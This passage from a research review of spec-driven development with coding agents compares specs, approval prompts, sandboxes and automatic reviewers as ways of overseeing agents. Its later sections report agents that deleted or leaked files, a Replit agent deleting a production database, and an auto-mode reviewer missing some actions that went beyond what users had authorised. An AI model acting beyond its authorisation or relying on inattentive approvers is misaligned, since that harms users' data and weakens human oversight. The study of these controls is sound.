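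The project changed the team's size, its tools and its use of specifications at the same time, so the saving cannot be credited to the specs. The paper attributes much of the shorter schedule to the engineer no longer waiting for meetings and handoffs between specialists. Each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to deliver as the engineer's output rose, because validation periods and accessibility approvals limited delivery speed. This matches Chen and Stratton's finding that human checks limit how much of the extra code turns into finished software.

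The bank's experience supports the idea that a spec helps when it contains information an agent would otherwise have to guess. The most common cause of rework was an undocumented agreement about how an older system behaved. When the spec left it out, the agents wrote code that broke it. The paper reports that the repairs took more effort than a fuller spec would have, though it gives no hours. In the break-even condition, R alone exceeded the effort of writing the missing detail. Writing it required someone who knew the older systems, and this engineer had worked with the bank's systems for four years.

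## What practitioners report and what their repositories show

The bank's engineer and Farrag's three teams are individual cases. Agarwal and colleagues looked more broadly. They interviewed people who use specifications with coding agents, read what developers wrote about the practice on Reddit, and analysed specification files in public repositories. Their study is the fullest account so far of how developers use SDD, but it did not measure defects or working time.

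### Three sources and their biases

| Source | Size | What it can show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 21 people | Habits, reasons, perceived benefits and costs | Volunteers who already used SDD |
| Reddit | 99 relevant posts and comments | Experiences and complaints | Popular posts |
| Repositories | 266, with 36,890 spec files | What specs contain, who commits them and how often | Popular projects, mostly using OpenSpec |

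Eight of the interviewees had built and released an SDD tool. The researchers treated these tool makers' accounts as the recommended practice and compared them with what the 13 tool users did. The interviewer followed up a theme only after a participant raised it, so the counts below are minimums. If 14 people mentioned token costs, the other seven may have had the same problem without mentioning it.

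The repositories come from a corpus of 470,795 specification files in 73,030 repositories, plus a separate collection of Kiro's files. To exclude homework, copied templates and brief experiments, the researchers kept only projects that used a recognised tool and had an open-source licence, at least ten GitHub stars, and at least ten commits that touched a spec. The last condition alone cut the number of projects from 1,031 to 266. The sample therefore represents enthusiasts who persisted with specs and provides little evidence about projects that tried one and stopped.

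OpenSpec accounts for 78% of the files. Kiro appears in more repositories than OpenSpec in the corpus (12,497 versus 8,926) but far fewer in the sample (13 versus 165). OpenSpec's users write a new spec for every change and later archive it, which probably helps their projects reach ten commits.

### More reliable agents or better models

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees reported that specs made agents' work more reliable. Tool users described better code, less debugging, and longer tasks that agents could complete with little supervision. Tool makers talked more about what a spec gives the agent, such as memory that lasts between sessions.

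But the interviewees could not separate this benefit from the rapid improvements in the models over the same months. One concluded that the change "has largely to do with models becoming so much better". A team on Reddit that had used SDD for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The experiments described earlier held the model constant, and some still found gains from a written spec, though often of only a few percentage points. The interviewees are therefore probably right that specs can help, but their impressions are not a reliable measure of how much.

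A few participants also reported better understanding between developers and other roles. A product owner told one of them, "Now I see what my developers are doing". This benefit came from the few organisations where developers exchanged specs with colleagues in other roles. In developer-only teams, a spec was mostly an extra document to read.

### The work moves into planning

| Effect of SDD mentioned in interviews | Participants, out of 21 |
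|---|---|
| Token and model costs | 14 |
| Extra time | 10 |
| Faster delivery | 7 |
| Fewer tokens or less rework | 7 |
| Less review or mental effort | 5 |

Three people reported both extra time and faster delivery, though participants generally credited the faster delivery to AI rather than SDD. Four of the five who reported less review or mental effort were tool makers, who said that reading a concise spec had replaced reading code. Several tool users, however, found that long, agent-written specs added to their load.

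Many participants said they did more planning to reduce rework and review later. One tool user complained that planning consumed 80% of the tokens. Another said that implementing the code was now the easiest part.

The only direct comparison of token use and running time comes from the same Reddit team that could not prove an improvement. Its spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. This is one team's report on its own work, and the ratios could be quite different for other tasks and tools. But they are roughly in line with the extra costs in *SpecFirst* and the longer runs in Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment.

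For a company, the extra tokens probably still cost less than the developer's planning time. People who paid for their own tokens were the most concerned about them.

### Large features and urgent repairs

Only a few practitioners used spec-driven development for every task. Most wrote specs mainly for large new features and skipped them for small changes, bugs, prototypes and one-off scripts. They also skipped specs when work was urgent. One participant said of repairing a live system, "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow".

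The repositories fit this account. The researchers had a language model label 1,000 of the documents by purpose. They estimated from the labels that 82% of specs describe new features and 16.5% describe bug fixes, with some describing both. These figures don't measure what share of developers' features or fixes had a spec.

Eight interviewees decided whether to write a spec mainly by the task's size or complexity, and seven by its risk or uncertainty. In the break-even condition, size mostly affects how much rework a spec can save, while risk affects the cost of an escaped defect. A rule based on size alone would not require a spec for a one-line edit that could delete a customer's archive. In an InfoQ article, Garg recommends considering both stakes and difficulty, and writing specs for regulated, long-lived systems but not for throwaway scripts. No interviewee described a team-wide rule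 for when a task needs a spec.

Skipping the spec during an urgent repair can be sensible, because every minute of delay may hurt users. But the code can drift from the spec unless the team corrects the spec afterwards, and that work is easy to put off once the urgent problem has gone.

### How closely people read

Agents drafted the specs for nearly all the participants, who supplied the intent and reviewed the result. Many did not read the whole draft:

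| | Read in full | Read in part | Left mainly to agents | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool users | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Tool makers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Ten of the 13 tool users therefore worked from specs they had not fully read. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specs together, so whether someone reads the full spec may depend as much on the organisation as on the person.

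Length alone does not explain the skimming. Excluding OpenSpec's change records, the typical repository's specs had a median length of 673 words, which takes about seven minutes to read at the speed *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* assumes. But the plans and task lists that accompany a spec can be much longer, and a developer may have several changes to approve in a day.

Developers who read only part of a specification may still catch most misunderstandings if they read the right parts closely. One tool maker pointed out that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what people want, while much of the rest is background for the agent. Handing the review to another agent, however, removes the only point at which a person decides what the software should do.

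Most participants relied on agent-written tests to check the code, and eight described verification as difficult or unsolved. Two of the 11 who defined the expected behaviour themselves or reviewed the agent's tests said this, compared with six of the other ten. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that human effort is better spent on acceptance criteria than on reading code line by line.

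### One author and one commit

In the repository sample, 98.3% of the spec files with a recorded history have a single author. In 63% of the repositories, only one person has ever committed a change to a spec. Comments attached to specs during code review are rare, and bots wrote 68.5% of them. People started 112 comment threads on specs, in 31 of the 266 repositories.

These figures provide little evidence of the shared review that tool makers recommend, but they do not prove that nobody else read the specs. A team can discuss a document in a meeting or chat, and many projects commit specs without a pull request.

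The researchers also found that 81.5% of spec files have only one recorded commit. Much of this figure comes from the way OpenSpec stores files, so it does not show that developers write specs once and never update them. When a change is complete, OpenSpec moves its spec to an archive, and the researchers' records do not follow a file to its new location, so the count omits earlier edits. Archived files make up more than half of the sample, and 95% of them have one commit. Among the remaining files, the share is about two-thirds.

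OpenSpec also keeps a lasting spec for each part of a system. Only 47% of these specs have a single commit, and 30% have three or more. Some projects therefore maintain their specs, although a commit may only correct a typo. Ten interviewees kept a spec up to date as the system changed, six let old change records accumulate, and three discarded specs after use.

### Two kinds of drift

Fourteen participants reported differences between spec and code. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways in which drift arises, using the example of a login session:

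- In implementation drift, the spec says that a session expires after 30 minutes, but the agent writes code that lets it last 60. The code is wrong.
- In spec decay, the team later decides that 60 minutes is right and changes the code, but nobody updates the spec. The spec is wrong.

In both cases, an automatic check finds 30 minutes in one place and 60 in the other. The check cannot determine which number the team wants, so a person has to decide. If nobody does, an agent that later follows the outdated spec may wrongly change the code back to 30 minutes.

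Implementation drift and spec decay have different causes and remedies. Tool users reported most of the implementation drift, which fits measurements of how often agents break rules. People on Reddit blamed the model or their own instructions, and responded by writing down conventions they had left implicit. Participants who saw spec decay blamed incomplete or unconnected specs. They limited what their specs covered or linked specs to one another, because a small change "might be related to 10 other features".

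Implementation detail probably makes the decay of specs worse. Most tool makers kept it out of the spec, but 77.6% of the specs in the repositories contained some. Three-quarters of those named classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. Renaming a function can make such a spec false even though the software behaves as before. Developers add the detail for good reasons, such as describing an internal system that the agent has no information about. The researchers recommend marking such detail as relevant only to the current change.

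Specs that also run as tests offer a partial solution. *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development* (jeremydmiller, 2026), written by a developer who builds tools for such specs, suggests they could be much more valuable than new modelling languages. Executable specs cannot cover the reasons behind a decision, or any requirement that nobody turned into an example.

### Whether the thinking matters more than the document

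Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of a spec's benefit over casual prompting may come from the developer working out what they want before delegating the task. On this view, the spec helps by making people think before they accept an AI's output. If so, other ways of planning, such as the plan modes built into Cursor and Claude Code, should help about as much.

Nine interviewees said that specs helped their own thinking. Some said that writing a spec clarified the goal, and others noticed gaps in their thinking when they read the agent's draft. In *Get grilled before you write the spec*, Siddiqi (2026) still sees a place for specs after about 300 of them, but now prefers to have the agent question the developer first and reports that this results in less bloat.

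To test the idea, the researchers propose giving developers the same tasks under three conditions, with several versions of a model:

1. The developer writes a spec and gives it to the agent.
2. The developer writes a spec, but the agent never sees it.
3. The developer writes no spec.

If developers in the first two conditions do equally well and beat those in the third, the benefit came from the thinking. If only those in the first condition do better, it came from the agent having the document.

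The second condition is hard to set up cleanly. A developer who has just written a spec will probably repeat much of it in the prompt, so the agent receives the content anyway. If the researchers fixed the prompt in advance, the developer could convey their clearer intention only through later corrections. Adding a fourth group, in which developers answer an agent's questions without writing a spec, would show whether a few minutes of questioning can replace the document.

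Clarification cannot be the whole explanation, because in the earlier experiments of *SpecFirst* and Dhuri, a written text improved the results even though no developer had thought through the individual tasks. Clarification is more likely to matter when the missing information is a choice the developer has not yet made.

If the benefit of a spec comes from the thinking that goes into writing it, a rule that requires one may fail for developers who let an agent draft it and then skim the result. They would still spend time on the document, but without doing that thinking.

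### Why teams resisted

The developer spends time preparing the spec, and whoever buys the tokens pays for the planning. Much of the benefit goes to teammates and agents who change the software months later. This widens the gap between the company's interest and the developer's, especially if the developer will have moved to another project by then.

Five participants reported that their teams resisted SDD, and four of the five had introduced it themselves. One said it had been successful "because I enjoyed it", but that the whole team needed to switch. Tool users mentioned practical obstacles, such as setting up the software and working from a command line, as well as colleagues' anxiety about agents taking over parts of their jobs. Tool makers thought organisations treated SDD as a choice of tool when it was a change in how people work together.

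The lack of evidence added to the problem, because teammates can see the extra documents but not any misunderstandings the documents prevent. One participant wanted research to show to customers "because people don't believe experience". The customers' doubt was reasonable, since the participants could prove little themselves.

An organisation can adopt SDD as a shared process so that the extra work does not fall on one enthusiast. *Engineering the Frontier Firm* (Orint and Hirning, 2026) describes how Microsoft's internal IT organisation did this after AI tools had made individual developers faster without making teams more productive. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Spec Kit, so it has an interest in presenting the change as a success. Some organisations in Agarwal and colleagues' study met resistance after adopting SDD as a process.

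### A defender and a critic

In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, Bouchery (2026) defends updating the spec first even for tiny changes. Bouchery's agents update the spec, a person approves it, and the agents then derive tests from it and write the code last. A colleague who had to change a single port number found this procedure rather heavy. But while updating the spec, the team discovered that its "primary" and "replica" database addresses led to the same place, and that only the port number separated writes from reads. Nobody had recorded this, and a careless change could have sent data to the wrong database. Bouchery thinks a spec is useful mostly months later, when someone returns to the project.

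In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), the developer rejects the practice after the go-kart trial described earlier and claims to work about ten times faster without it. The developer also argues that code is a formal language that people can test and reason about, while prose specs are not, and that developers rarely return to a specification once a feature works. In the developer's view, AI has made code so quick to produce that a team can try something and throw it away, and long planning documents waste that advantage. The developer expects coding agents' own planning abilities to overtake any fixed set of prompts.

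Each author draws on a setting that favours their conclusion. The Scott Logic trial ended when the feature worked, so it could not show benefits to a later maintainer. Bouchery reports the port change that revealed a hidden constraint, but not how many small changes went through the same procedure without revealing anything. If one such discovery prevents a 40-hour incident and each small spec takes 15 minutes (both invented figures), the procedure breaks even at one discovery in 160 changes. For a hobby app, where the same mistake might take an hour to fix, it would break even at one in four.

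They also agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The Scott Logic developer values records of architecture and the reasons for decisions, and the rule about the port number is such a record. They mainly disagree about whether a team should write such records before the code.

In *The Spec Can Come Later*, Fowler (2026) argues for writing the specification after building the software. Fowler's first attempts to specify a system are always wrong, because some requirements become visible only when an implementation breaks them. A developer can build until something works, extract a spec from the result, and have an agent rebuild the software from that spec to see what it left out. Someone still has to decide which behaviors of the first build are requirements and which are accidents, since a faithful rebuild also reproduces the bugs.

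In *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count*, Andrew Ng says he would rather spend about 10 minutes on an inferior spec, let an agent build for about 20, and revise the spec after seeing the result than spend about an hour on the design. The first versions of many of his apps had confusing screens that planning would not have revealed. He limits this advice to quick prototypes and unfamiliar kinds of application. For large systems, he recommends choosing the architecture in advance, because a poor choice of database or outside supplier is hard to undo.

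## Evidence on developers who skip or weaken slow controls

Fowler and Ng openly put off the specification. Other developers keep a control in name but stop carrying it out, and their own accounts don't reliably show how often this happens.

### Claimed and recorded testing

In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) used editor plug-ins to log when 2,443 programmers read, wrote or ran code and tests over two and a half years. About half did no testing in their editors. Programmers believed they spent half of their time on tests, but the logs showed only a quarter.

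The recordings also show that developers seldom followed TDD. An earlier phase of the research covered 416 developers for five months. According to Never Work in Theory's *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (2016), developers ran no tests in 85% of sessions, and only 4% of the sessions with a test run followed the cycle of red, green and refactor, or about six in every thousand sessions overall. In the larger study, the project that ranked second for TDD use in June 2017 belonged to a video channel that demonstrates the method, yet it followed TDD for only 37% of its changes.

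The plug-ins missed tests that developers ran from a command line or left to a server, so the true figures are probably higher. But users of the main plug-in received reports on their own testing, which may have attracted people who cared more about testing than most developers. The researchers did not select teams that had to use TDD, so the study shows how rare the practice is where nobody enforces it, but not how often developers break a rule requiring it.

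Making a control faster may not be enough to change this. In the earlier phase, developers with fast tests did not run them more often than developers with slow ones.

### What people do with approval prompts

Approval prompts are the most closely observed control on coding agents. The agent stops mid-task to ask permission to run a command, change a file or open a connection, and the developer allows or refuses the action.

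For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Still, 77% checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

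Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. For at least one kind, 64% often did so. That share would be around 90% if the habits were independent, so the same people are probably lax about several kinds of action, while about a third are lax about none.

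Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also tire of prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were less careful than other developers with six of the seven kinds of action.

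People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures may be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports direct measurements. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. To find out how closely people read, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

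Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user:

| | Model blocked the command | Model allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the model let through, so human review added little to the automatic check. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer on a live system. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, since it was replacing them. Even so, developers three times as attentive as these testers would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

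Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 80 of these reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command. Of the cases with a known recovery outcome, 40% involved permanent loss.

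We cannot tell from these reports how much automatic approval adds to the danger. The 80 reports involving automatic approval make up 28% of the total, but Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 began with permission checks switched off. If that share held for every tool throughout the period, automatic approval would be only slightly over-represented in the reports. The real share is unknown, and people who had switched off the checks may be less willing to report what happened.

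### Neglect or a different kind of supervision

Figures from Anthropic allow a more favourable interpretation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The share of sessions with full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% for new users to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole and step in when something goes wrong.

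The settings may explain part of the rise in interruptions. Developers who receive prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but those who have switched prompts off have to interrupt it. More interruptions therefore do not mean that people catch more mistakes. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave, for example by setting harder tasks.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it in other ways. In 48 of 77 comparisons, greater autonomy went with less scrutiny of the actions an agent asked to take. In 110 further comparisons, greater autonomy never went with significantly more use of safeguards.

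The two kinds of supervision also catch different mistakes. Developers in the same survey mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. Watching the agent's overall work is a reasonable way to catch a misunderstanding, because the developer can discard the code, but a poor way to catch a command that deletes a database or sends out a password, because the harm may happen before anyone can interrupt. Automatically approving such commands without any other protection is negligent, however experienced the user.

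### How far a prompt resembles a specification

An approval prompt and a specification both make the agent wait for a person, and they can take similar amounts of time. Anthropic writes of dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. If each took 15 seconds (an assumed figure), 200 prompts would take 50 minutes, roughly what the engineers in Farrag's pilot spent on the spec and plan for a medium-sized feature. But developers answer prompts in scattered moments, while they do most of the work on a spec in one block before any code exists.

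Permission prompts wear down attention through repetition, while a developer who approves two or three plans a day has less chance to become numb to them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of permission prompts. This gap is partly because plans need changes more often than routine commands do, and because people who ask for a plan presumably want to read it. Still, a 39% rejection rate is hard to reconcile with reflexive approval. The danger with a specification is that busy developers will skip or skim it because of its size, as many of the tool users in Agarwal and colleagues' interviews did.

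Writing a specification can also clarify the developer's thinking, whereas they learn nothing from approving a command to list some files. A spec takes more effort than an approval, but it also benefits the individual developer more.

Asking people to make decisions in advance doesn't help if they postpone them. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. It compared rules that people wrote beforehand with approval of each action and with an automatic reviewer. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through. A specification that leaves hard questions open could fail in the same way, because the agent would raise them when the developer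 wanted it to keep going.

### Rules that employers impose

An employer can require a control that developers would not choose. Amazon is a prominent example, although press reports and the company disagree about what Amazon required.

Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes an internal memo that steered engineers towards Kiro. Amazon said in the memo that it would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to support more AI development tools from other companies. The memo concerned the choice of tool, not how engineers used it. A Kiro user can approve a design without reading it, so even if every engineer had complied, the memo would not have guaranteed specification-first oversight.

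Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (March 2026) carried a Financial Times report about a series of outages at Amazon's online shop. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for such changes, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. A later Fortune article (2026) adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document, and that someone had removed a reference to AI before a meeting.

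In Amazon's account, the one AI-related incident occurred when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a second signature on AI-written code would not have prevented it, because the error came from the document. An outdated specification can cause the same problem. Required sign-offs could also cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

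Amazon later revised its guideline for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, writes that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that the company wants engineers to embrace AI but also to recognise when it doesn't help. Unlike a usage target, which only gives engineers a reason to use the tool, judging them by results could make them bear more of the damage from a defect and so give them a personal reason to use controls that work.

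Employers can also change the default settings. According to Anthropic, its customer Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Gusto, another customer, adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely.

### Controls that need less attention

A sandbox limits which files and connections an agent's commands can reach, so the agent can work with fewer prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Some interviewees also paid less attention there, which is a mild form of risk compensation.

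Sandbox boundaries that didn't fit the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox pushed users to disable it. Agents could still delete project files or leak credentials inside the boundary. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that such limits tend to widen over time, because every "always allow" extends them and nothing narrows them again. They cite an agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database in 2025 after an over-broad configuration gave it access.

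Another design lets the agent act but keeps its changes separate from the user's files until the user accepts them. YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built this way, also shows the agent the effects of each command, so the agent can undo its own mistakes, and prompts the user before sensitive access such as reading a private key. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less user input.

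YoloFS replaces many small approvals with one review at the end, so its protection depends heavily on the user reading that review. It also covers only files. If an agent sends an email or changes a remote database, the filesystem can't undo it.

Automatic reviewers save more attention because they answer the prompts themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company's version works:

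1. The tool allows file reading, searches and edits inside the project without a review, since version control lets the user inspect and reverse the edits.
2. A model checks most other actions, including shell commands. It gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

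On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second look cut the share that the reviewer wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the share it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A specification that states what the agent may do could help, as explicit rules did in the earlier experiment on permission checkers.

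Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their habits or tasks may explain part of both results.

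Users who rely on an automatic reviewer give up some control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often made people choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer with little transparency or user control. Anthropic lets users add their own rules, but warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. An automatic reviewer also checks actions rather than purposes, so it would not catch that the agent had set a reset link to last 30 minutes instead of the intended 15.

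A team can also keep a slow control but use it only for risky work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defect would take 400 hours to deal with in ten of a hundred tasks and 10 hours in the other ninety. As in the earlier example, a spec takes 1.86 hours to write and lowers the chance of a defect by eight percentage points. Writing specs for all hundred tasks saves a net 206 hours, and writing them for only the ten risky tasks saves 301. The selective approach saves more time unless the team fails to recognise almost a third of the risky tasks.

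In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Reserving checks for risky tasks requires someone to decide which tasks are risky. A developer in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor, and the lax approvals among developers of safety-critical systems suggest that high stakes do not guarantee care. An automatic rule based on which files a change touches would not rely on that judgement, but it would miss risks that arise elsewhere.

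When the agent drafts the specification, the developer saves writing time but does less of the thinking, so reading the draft closely matters more. Developers reject many plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they do examine an agent's draft, at least when they have chosen to see one. They may be less attentive if their employer requires a plan for every task, because a plan for a trivial change would soon feel like another prompt.
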